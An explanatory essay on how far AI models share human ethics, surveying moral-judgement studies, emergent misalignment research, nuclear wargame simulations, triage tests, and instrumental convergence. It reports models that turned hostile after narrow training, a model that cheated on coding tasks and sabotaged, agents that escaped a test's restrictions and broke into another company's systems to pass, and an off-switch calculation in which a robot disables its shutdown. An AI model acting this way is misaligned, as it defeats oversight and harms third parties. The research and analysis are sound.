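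People who want machines to share human ethics presumably want only some of it, since the list also includes avenging a dead relative, obeying superiors, and favouring one's own family and group. An AI system that favoured other AI systems would be following the last of these principles, and most people would find that alarming.

### The same principles in a different order

Curry and colleagues could record whether a society approved of something, but not how strongly. They had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently. Some seemed to put family before the wider group, while others did the reverse. In some, people had an overwhelming duty to take revenge, but in others keeping the group together mattered more.

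People who share seven principles can still rank them in 5,040 different orders. Knowing that people everywhere value both family and fairness doesn't help an official choose between her brother and a better-qualified stranger. People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it covers. Nearly all of the 60 societies valued respect for property, but they differed over who could own what, including whether people could own one another.

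*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) measured how people resolve such conflicts. Its website showed accidents in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car must kill one of two groups. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions about which group to spare. The accidents varied in nine ways, including the number of people in each group, their ages, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

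People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, so people chose the young about three times in four. Nearly half a million visitors also gave their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences.

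Countries differed much more in how strong their preferences were. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American countries, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. Awad told MIT News that the main preferences were "to some degree universally agreed upon" but that the degree varied.

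The visitors chose to take part, so they are not representative of their countries. They were probably younger and keener on technology than most people. They also had to choose one group and could not say the car should pick at random, so some of the weaker preferences may be tie-breakers that nobody would defend.

Even a strong and widespread preference may be wrong. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving said that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the data. Many ethicists would consider a car better for following the commission's rule, even though it would then lack a common human moral judgement.

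All this weakens the popular argument in one respect. If humans have no single ranking of values, a machine can only match the ranking of some particular people, and others could complain just as fairly that it lacks their ethics. The shared principles are still worth having, because a machine that did not treat killing as wrong would be dangerous in all 130 countries.

### Stating, applying and acting

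A politician may be able to say that most people think bribery is wrong. She applies that judgement consistently if she condemns bribery in her own party as well as in others. She acts on it if she refuses a bribe. A politician could do only the first of these, or only the first two.

An AI model, too, may be able to state human moral judgements without applying them consistently, or do both without acting on them. The popular argument depends mostly on how models act. Nearly all tests of models' morality are questions and answers, so they measure whether a model can state human judgements or apply them consistently. These tests are easy to run thousands of times and endanger nobody, but a model can do well on them and still behave badly.

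### Do models give the answers that people give?

Models have been able to give roughly human answers in easy cases for several years. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' predictions with 940 people's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

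These results are compatible. Suppose people give three acts 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and a model gives them 1, 5.5 and 10. The correlation is perfect, but no rating matches. For many purposes this wouldn't matter much, since the model still rates the same act as worst, but it would matter if someone used the ratings to set punishments. Both models are also old. One dates from 2022 and the other, GPT-4o, from 2024.

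Researchers have also given the Moral Machine's accident dilemmas to language models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports that most versions of GPT-4o favoured larger groups about as much as people do. Converted into shares of choices, the reported figures show that these versions spared humans over pets about 95% of the time, against 80% for people, and law-abiding pedestrians about 90% of the time, against 70%. But they spared the young only about 60% of the time, against 75%. On age, GPT-4o was therefore further from the public than a typical person is, and closer to the German commission.

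Earlier models also tended to extremes. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly agreed with people about sparing humans and larger groups, but made more uncompromising decisions than people did. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that models' moral preferences changed with the language of the question.

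All these tests measure whether a model can state what people think, not whether it cares.

### Why people like the advice

People often rate models' moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes "The Ethicist" column in *The New York Times*. American readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

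A high rating does not show that the advice was right, because readers may have been responding to the model's style, which is usually fluent, warm and well organised. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by university undergraduates and by GPT-4, without telling them who had written each one. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply that GPT-4 was rated higher because of its style.

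*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a way to reduce this problem. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, then asked people with experience of ethical decisions to compare its advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from his column. This makes the comparison fairer, but the participants still judged how useful the advice seemed, and the study did not test whether it worked.

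Convincing advice is a problem if the adviser contradicts itself. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for it and sometimes against it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that the advice still swayed the people who read it. The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say what the advice was and who had given it.

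### Do the answers survive rewording?

Suppose a badly injured deer is lying by the road, and a friend is willing to kill it to end its suffering. He may be waiting for you to tell him to do it, or he may be about to do it unless you stop him. A person who thinks the deer should die will say yes to "Will you have him do it?" and no to "Will you stop him?" A person who answers no to both lets the deer live in the first case and die in the second, and seems to care mainly about not getting involved. Psychologists call this omission bias.

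*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 such pairs of questions. The table shows how often each model answered no to both, answered yes to both, or favoured the same outcome in both versions.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
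| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Two of the small models favoured the same outcome less than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin for every answer. In each of the three model families with a small and a large version, the larger one was more consistent.

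The percentages exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues chose hard cases. They had a language model answer as a follower of each of five moral theories, and kept the scenarios in which the theories led to opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% across the eight models on these scenarios, and 17% on a random selection from the full set. Asking a model to consider moral principles before it answered made it more consistent, but sometimes made it more likely to say yes to both. The study had no human comparison group.

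In the most thorough test of recent models, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 20 dilemmas included assisted dying and sacrificing one person for others, and most came word for word from earlier studies. Huang asked about each in paired forms, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?".

Let *p*₁ be the probability that a model supports breaking a moral rule for the greater good when it has to say "yes" to do so, and let *p*₂ be the same probability when it has to say "no". Huang calculates two quantities:

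- stance = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1
- bias = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Stance and bias both range from −1 to 1. A model that supports breaking the rule 90% of the time in one form of the question and 50% in the other has a stance of 0.4 and a bias of 0.4. It leans towards breaking the rule, but an auditor who asked only one form would badly misjudge how strongly.

The bias may come from a preference for the word "no", for the last option, or for affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these by changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without a reasoning stage, had an overall bias of −0.91, nearly the largest possible. Most of that came from the word "no" and the rest from the order. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no overall bias in the yes/no test, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming.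 In a yes/no question, a bias towards affirming can cancel a bias towards the word "no", so a model with both can appear unbiased.

Every configuration Huang tested had at least one such bias. Claude Opus 5 had only small ones when it reasoned at length, but several when it did not reason first.

The models do seem to have a fairly steady moral leaning, though a yes/no question can distort it. When Huang asked them to rate each option on a scale, the ratings stayed fairly stable across 24 versions of the question. He also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. These classifications agreed well with the ratings, and the typical correlation was 0.87. This steadiness is reassuring, but anyone who relies on a single yes or no from a model may be misled.

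*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that the order and wording of moral questions also shift people's answers, and that it is unsettled whether models are more sensitive to them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people and models directly on two biases in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans, then ran further studies with 474 and 491 people.

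The models had a stronger omission bias than the people. Unlike the people, most models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse a model's advice about the same act. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. However, the models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. Maier told PsyPost that people should not "uncritically rely on advice from large language models".

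Some earlier comparisons between models and people may be unreliable for the same reason. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that previous findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

These tests all measure consistency, so a model with terrible values could pass them. A model that always chose the outcome in which the deer suffers longest would be consistent.

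### How many lives is a life worth?

Some tests seem to show that models have values that nobody intended to give them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a different number in another. They report that the choices formed a coherent set of preferences, and that more capable models were more coherent. They call some of the preferences "shocking", including that some models valued themselves above humans. They also concluded that GPT-4o valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

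No model said that one Pakistani life was worth several American lives. Mazeika and colleagues worked out such exchange rates indirectly. They gave each outcome a utility, a number chosen so that the model usually picks the outcome with the higher one. Then they fitted a curve to show how utility rises with the number of lives *N*:

utility = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *a* measures how much the number of lives affects the model's choices, and *b* measures how much those choices favour the country. If *a* is the same for two countries and their values of *b* differ by *d*, then one life in the favoured country is worth e<sup>*d*/*a*</sup> lives in the other.

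Suppose *d* is 0.23. If *a* is 0.5, one life in the favoured country is worth about 1.6 lives in the other. If *a* is 0.1, it is worth about 10. The bias towards the country is the same in both cases, and the rate is more extreme in the second only because the model is less sensitive to the number of lives. A large exchange rate may therefore mean that a model is strongly biased between countries, or that it is slightly biased and has a different defect, low sensitivity to the number of lives.

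A simpler objection is that the original test made GPT-4o pick one of the two groups. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when the researchers let the model give a neutral answer, it valued lives in different countries equally.

This objection seems mostly right. A person who has to call heads or tails may call heads more often without thinking heads is better. But the forced answers still matter, because some systems will have to rank people. If a company uses a model to sort applications and allows no ties, a slight preference between nationalities could affect thousands of people. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models and found significant biases when dilemmas involved attributes that discrimination law typically protects.

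It is also doubtful that a model has one fixed set of values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models ranked countries differently depending on the setting in which they were deployed. If this is right, testing a model in a laboratory may reveal little about its preferences when a bank uses it.

### How training produces moral judgements

A language model picks up moral attitudes while learning to predict text. To predict how "She felt ashamed because she had" continues, it has to learn what people feel ashamed of. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) emphasise in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text.

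A model can absorb human prejudices in the same way. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models both tend to blame driverless cars more than human drivers. The text also includes the words of murderers and swindlers, so a model at this stage can continue a con man's letter as easily as a sermon.

Developers then train the model to answer as a particular kind of character, usually a helpful and harmless assistant. They often start by showing it examples of good answers. After that, many use human ratings. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

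1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, so it also learns whatever the raters liked for bad reasons.

Developers can also train a model on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then replaces the human raters and picks the answer that better fits the principles. Writing the principles down makes the intended values easier for outsiders to inspect and dispute, but the model still has to interpret them, because a principle such as "avoid harm" does not settle whether to kill the deer.

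Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the later training that makes them polite, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both the omission bias and the preference for "no". They did not establish why. One plausible explanation is that raters reward caution, and that a model often rewarded for declining dangerous requests learns to favour "no" and "do nothing" in general.

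### When bad training spreads

Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. None of the examples discussed ethics. They then asked the model a selection of questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of the time, it gave alarming answers, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

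The flawed code was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the researchers trained the model on the same sort of code, but the users in the examples had asked for the flaws to teach a security class. That model did not become hostile. The difference seems to lie in what the examples imply about the assistant, since someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who helps a teacher.

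Later work supports this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI examined models that had become misaligned in this way and found a pattern of internal activity that was also strong when a model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern in a normal model made its answers worse, and weakening it in a misaligned one made them better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the misaligned model. Narrow training appears to have brought out a bad character the model had already learned from human writing.

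Anthropic researchers found a similar effect later in 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

These experiments complicate the claim that machines lack human ethics. The hostile model had learned much about human ethics, but its training led it to imitate the wrong people. The experiments also show that a good score on a moral test can become outdated, because further training on an apparently unrelated task may change the model's character. But even the sabotage-trained GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions, and the researchers could reverse or prevent much of the damage once they knew its source.

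### From answers to conduct

Betley and colleagues mostly recorded what the model said, and a model's call to enslave humanity doesn't show that it would try to do so. To learn whether models act on human values, researchers need to observe their actions.

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared people with six models on everyday tasks that involve value judgements without mentioning them, such as choosing a restaurant tip. Every model chose a tip well below the customary 20% when told that the restaurant was in the United States. When told that it was in Japan, where tipping is rude, the models lowered the tip slightly but still left one.

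In three multiple-choice tasks, reordering the options greatly changed all six models' choices, but no order made those choices resemble people's. Paraphrasing the instructions usually made no difference. So a model's values in carrying out a task can differ from ours in ways a moral questionnaire would not reveal.

A bad tip does little harm, and these models handled no real money. Tests of more serious conduct need higher stakes, as in simulated military crises. They also need to give the model something to gain by behaving badly, because a model's condemnation of misconduct doesn't show how it would act if it could benefit and nobody was watching.

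## How do AI models decide when lives are at stake?

Language models that play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises usually end up threatening or using nuclear weapons. In emergency medicine, the better models agree moderately well with doctors. A model can decide differently from people because it has the facts wrong, because its briefing pushed it toward that decision, or because it is playing to win, so a difference is not necessarily a sign of inhuman values.

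### Nuclear crises with models in charge

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Over 21 games, each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

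In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached what Payne labels tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 16 games (76%), at least one side threatened cities.

| Model | Crossed the tactical line | Threatened cities or went further | Reached full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
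| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

No model made even a small concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to where they had started, which made up about 7% of all choices.

The models mostly justified their decisions by citing credibility, reputation and opportunities that would soon be gone. Claude, losing ground to a copy of itself, wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then ordered several nuclear strikes. Gemini called its own unpredictability a tool. GPT-5.2 usually wrote about avoiding a spiral towards nuclear war, and its opponents learned to exploit this. When a deadline meant that restraint would bring defeat, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive.

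These explanations may not be the real causes of the decisions. Payne made each model write its assessment before choosing, so the assessment could at least influence the choice. But GPT-5.2 often described accurately how its restraint was losing the game and remained restrained anyway.

### What the headline figures mean

News reports give different numbers for the same experiment. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical nuclear use at about 75%, which is probably a share of players rather than games. Based on the percentages in the table, 32 of the 42 players (76%) reached tactical nuclear use.

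Even the 95% figure may slightly overstate how often any model used a nuclear weapon. Payne's scale ranks threatening to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat would still count as having passed the level of a limited strike.

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which the software then randomly escalated. Payne had built in such accidents to imitate technical failures and misunderstandings, and at least one occurred in 86% of the games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly reports that in 86% of the games the models chose to go further than their own reasoning supported.

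The rules of the game also favour aggression. The side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory, and a side that gains enough territory wins. Nuclear war wears down both sides' forces, but deaths do not affect the score. No model made a concession, which is less puzzling than Payne suggests, because a leader who makes one gives up ground and gets nothing in return.

The rules cannot explain why the models behaved differently. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, though he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

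In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, whose full title includes the answer "We Don't Know", League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers with a border dispute.

### Older models and human experts

Earlier models also tended to escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models by having each one control all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 days. The models could choose from 27 kinds of action, including trade agreements, disarmament and nuclear attack. All five escalated to some degree, even when the simulation began without a crisis, and they tended to build up their armed forces.

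Nuclear attacks were rare for models that had received the usual training after pretraining. In the scenario without an initial crisis, they made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without that later training chose a nuclear attack in 7% of its actions, and once justified it with "We have it! Let's use it." This suggests that the later training can make a model much less violent. The comparison is imperfect because this version of GPT-4 could also process less text at once and did not receive the full history of past actions.

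Rivera and colleagues believe that people in similar wargames are more cautious, but they had no human players either. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and asked them, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team's discussion.

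For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically detectable difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

This study's results were mixed, although Payne cites it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon handle targeting. On a general measure of aggression, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored fairly close to the experts after simulating a discussion, while GPT-4o tended to be more aggressive.

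The discussions were poor. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no detectable difference to the decisions. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. The model may have followed the first priority at the expense of the third, which would be a bad decision that a human could also make.

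### Emergency rooms and scarce treatments

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven models with physicians on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital. The better models agreed moderately with the physicians' urgency scores, and none agreed closely enough to work unsupervised. They did better with children and with complaints that clearly involved one part of the body, and worse when they had to judge severity.

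Much of that disagreement may well be about facts. A doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while a model working from records has only what somebody wrote down. The doctors' scores are also imperfect as a standard, since a model's answer is sometimes right when it differs from a doctor's.

However, an urgency score also involves a value judgement, about how much risk is acceptable to avoid filling the department with people who could have gone home. Suppose that missing an emergency is *R* times as bad as sending someone to the emergency department unnecessarily, and that *p* is the probability that a patient has an emergency. Sending the patient is the better choice if *pR* is greater than 1 − *p*, or in other words if

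*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

A doctor whose *R* is 19 will send a patient for emergency care if the chance of an emergency is above 5%. A model whose *R* is 4 will do so only if the chance is above 20%. If both estimate the chance at 10%, the doctor sends the patient and the model does not, because their values differ. If the model's *R* is also 19 but it estimates the chance at 2% while the doctor still estimates 10%, the model again does not send the patient, this time because they disagree about the facts.

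*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate these cases. The researchers ask a model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a triage recommendation in another. They use many such pairs to work out the ratio of costs that best explains the model's decisions, then test whether instructions can change it. This method improves on counting disagreements, but it assumes that the model's stated probability is the one that affects its recommendation.

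In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) gave an OpenAI model 30,618 choices between two patients. They varied eight demographic and social traits while keeping clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit the same. A consistent preference for patients with a particular trait therefore cannot come from a medical judgement about who would benefit more. But the model had to pick someone, so the results may exaggerate a trivial preference, as forced choices did with GPT-4o and nationalities.

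*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) gives the clearest sign of an ethical pattern. It tested models on conflicts between values in the care of people with rare diseases, and every model put justice first, favouring equal distribution of resources over benefit to the patient. Whether that is a fault depends on the job. A health official dividing a budget should probably think this way, but most patients would want their own doctor to put them first.

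There is more agreement about what to do in mass-casualty events. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* notes that triage systems in different countries share a core principle of serving the greater good, balanced with individual needs. Researchers can therefore compare a model's decisions with rules that medical services already use, rather than with the opinions of survey respondents.

### Four explanations for a strange decision

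A model's decision may differ from a human's because of a factual error, the wording of the prompt, a tendency to treat the exercise as a game, or a real difference in values. Researchers can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Sign that the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Correct the model's factual estimates | The decision changes |
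| Prompt | Reword the briefing and remove loaded phrases | The decision changes although the situation has not |
| Game | Change how the game is scored or when it ends | The decision follows the score |
| Values | All of the above | The decision stays the same throughout |

In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 played against Gemini as the leader of a government facing overthrow, with a limit of 20 turns. It showed restraint for most of the game. In turn 19 it ordered several nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident generated by the game software turned them into an attack on the capital and cities. GPT-5.2 chose only the limited strikes, so its order for those is the decision to explain.

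GPT-5.2 may have miscalculated. It predicted that the strikes would halt the enemy without provoking attacks on its homeland. It won, but the accident had made its attack far larger, so we cannot tell whether the original plan would have worked. It may also have underestimated the risk of an accident, which was 5% to 15% for each action at the nuclear level.

The prompt probably had a large effect. The briefing said that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership, and that although the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, "all options must be considered". In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never went beyond a single limited strike. But those games also had different stories, so it is unclear how much the deadline changed its behavior. Running the same story without a deadline would help to answer this.

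There is also good evidence that GPT-5.2 was playing to win. It wrote that it wanted to force a halt before turn 20. The game ended at the deadline and whoever held more territory won, whereas a real government would still have had to deal with fallout, survivors and angry allies the next day. Ruthless moves in such a game don't necessarily show callousness, any more than sacrificing pawns in chess does.

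So there is little need to explain the strikes by a difference in values. If anything, GPT-5.2's concern to avoid population centres looks like a familiar human scruple, whereas Gemini threatened to attack them in another game. To show that GPT-5.2 cared less about nuclear war than people do, a study would have to find that it still ordered the strikes when given a neutral briefing, accurate forecasts and a score that counted the dead.

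A model might treat a real crisis like a game because it receives both as text, whereas people know when they are playing. The explanation that it was only a game is therefore not very reassuring. Rivera and colleagues told the models that the models' actions would have real consequences, and they escalated anyway, though they may still have treated the scenario as a game. Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton University whom Jacobs quotes, suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. If so, the tendency to treat decisions as a game would be dangerous even in a model with no objectionable values.

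### The people on the other side of the comparison

People often decide badly under pressure, so their decisions are a poor standard for judging AI models. In their wargame, Lamparth and colleagues told some expert teams that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and told others that it was not. They also varied how well trained the weapon's crew was. Neither change detectably affected what the experts recommended. A model that took this information into account would have differed from the experts by deciding more sensibly.

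In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the expert teams had to plan a response. About 65% of the teams that had begun with de-escalation now took aggressive action. The figure for GPT-4 was 73%, which is not clearly different given the margins of error.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites several studies in which people's choices about who should receive a kidney varied from person to person and over time. If someone makes different choices in the same case on two occasions, a model cannot match both. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* mentions 384 cases that an earlier analysis had excluded because physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant going to the emergency department at once.

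It is therefore better to judge both people and models by results where possible, such as how many patients survive, and by principles that people endorse when they have time to think. By that standard, some differences between models and people will favour the model.

Payne's results are still worrying, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and his models did so in most games. But real leaders have had far more to lose than players in a simulation. Without results from human players under the same rules, we don't know how much of the difference is due to the models. Some older evidence suggests that human players are more restrained. Rivera and colleagues cite a study of wargames from the 1950s in which heavily computerised games were more likely to end in nuclear use. Its author thought the computers failed to account for the moral costs.

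### From simulation to real decisions

A simulation can show that a model is capable of a certain kind of decision and what brings it out. GPT-5.2 would have looked very safe to anyone who tested it only without deadlines. But a simulation cannot realistically estimate how often a model would make the same decision in office, because that depends on who else is involved and what the model is permitted to do.

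In a real nuclear crisis, a model would most likely be an adviser. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already help shape human strategists' discussions. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

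That safeguard is useful only if the humans are willing to overrule the advice, and a president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning has very little time to question it. None of these games had a human leader receiving a model's advice, so we cannot learn from them how often a leader would follow it.

In medicine, researchers can run more realistic tests by using real patients' records. But in the study of 39,375 patients, nobody's treatment depended on the models' answers. In practice, a nurse might notice that a waiting patient was getting worse and move him up the queue, or might trust the model's answer and stop checking.

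Most government decisions, such as who receives a disability payment or whose child goes into care, are less dramatic than either of these. War games are a poor guide to such decisions. Lives can still depend on them, but an official can more easily gather evidence and hear an appeal.

### Many copies, one mistake

Even a model that makes fewer mistakes than people can be riskier if thousands of institutions use it. If three doctors review a scan and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If three copies of one model have the same error rate but always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, so the extra reviews don't reduce errors.

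Doctors learn from the same textbooks and share some blind spots, and a model can give different answers to the same question because its output is partly random. But two copies of a model with the same training and instructions are likely to have much more in common than two doctors, so a hospital that consults a second copy may treat its agreement as stronger confirmation than it is.

In a conflict, copies of a model can also react to one another. When Claude played itself in Payne's experiment, both sides reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2's game against itself was long and fairly peaceful, so a shared tendency can also keep the peace. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed, so these games only illustrate the possibility, but putting the same model on both sides could make its usual behaviour much more consequential.

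When every copy of a model makes the same mistake, the developer can correct them all once somebody finds it, while changing the habits of thousands of doctors may take years. But the mistake is hard to notice, because there may be nobody left who does the job differently enough to provide a comparison.

Using models from several developers would help if the models failed on different cases, but their values may be too similar for that. In the rare-disease dilemmas, all the models put justice first, though their secondary values differed, so a hospital that wanted someone to challenge that priority would have had to ask a person.

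## Would an AI with different values escape human control?

A machine that does not share human values has a reason to resist control whenever people might stop it from reaching its goal. That reason may be weak, and other things the machine values may outweigh it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped the restrictions of a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. Investigators concluded that most of the agents were trying to get a passing score.

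### Why a harmless goal can be dangerous

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi and one that looks for a cure for cancer both need electricity and computers, and neither can continue its work if someone switches it off.

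Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because not doing it would interfere with other things they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a shorter version from co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose a task is worth 10 to a robot, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will switch the robot off before it finishes. If it accepts the risk, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the switch, at a cost of 1 in time and effort, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. A robot that cares only about the task will disable the switch. More generally, if the task is worth *V*, the chance of a shutdown is *p* and removing that chance costs *c*, the robot gains by removing it whenever

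*pV* > *c*

Here *pV* is 3, so the robot would give up anything worth less than 3. The calculation involves no hostility or fear of death, and the task could even be delivering food to the poor.

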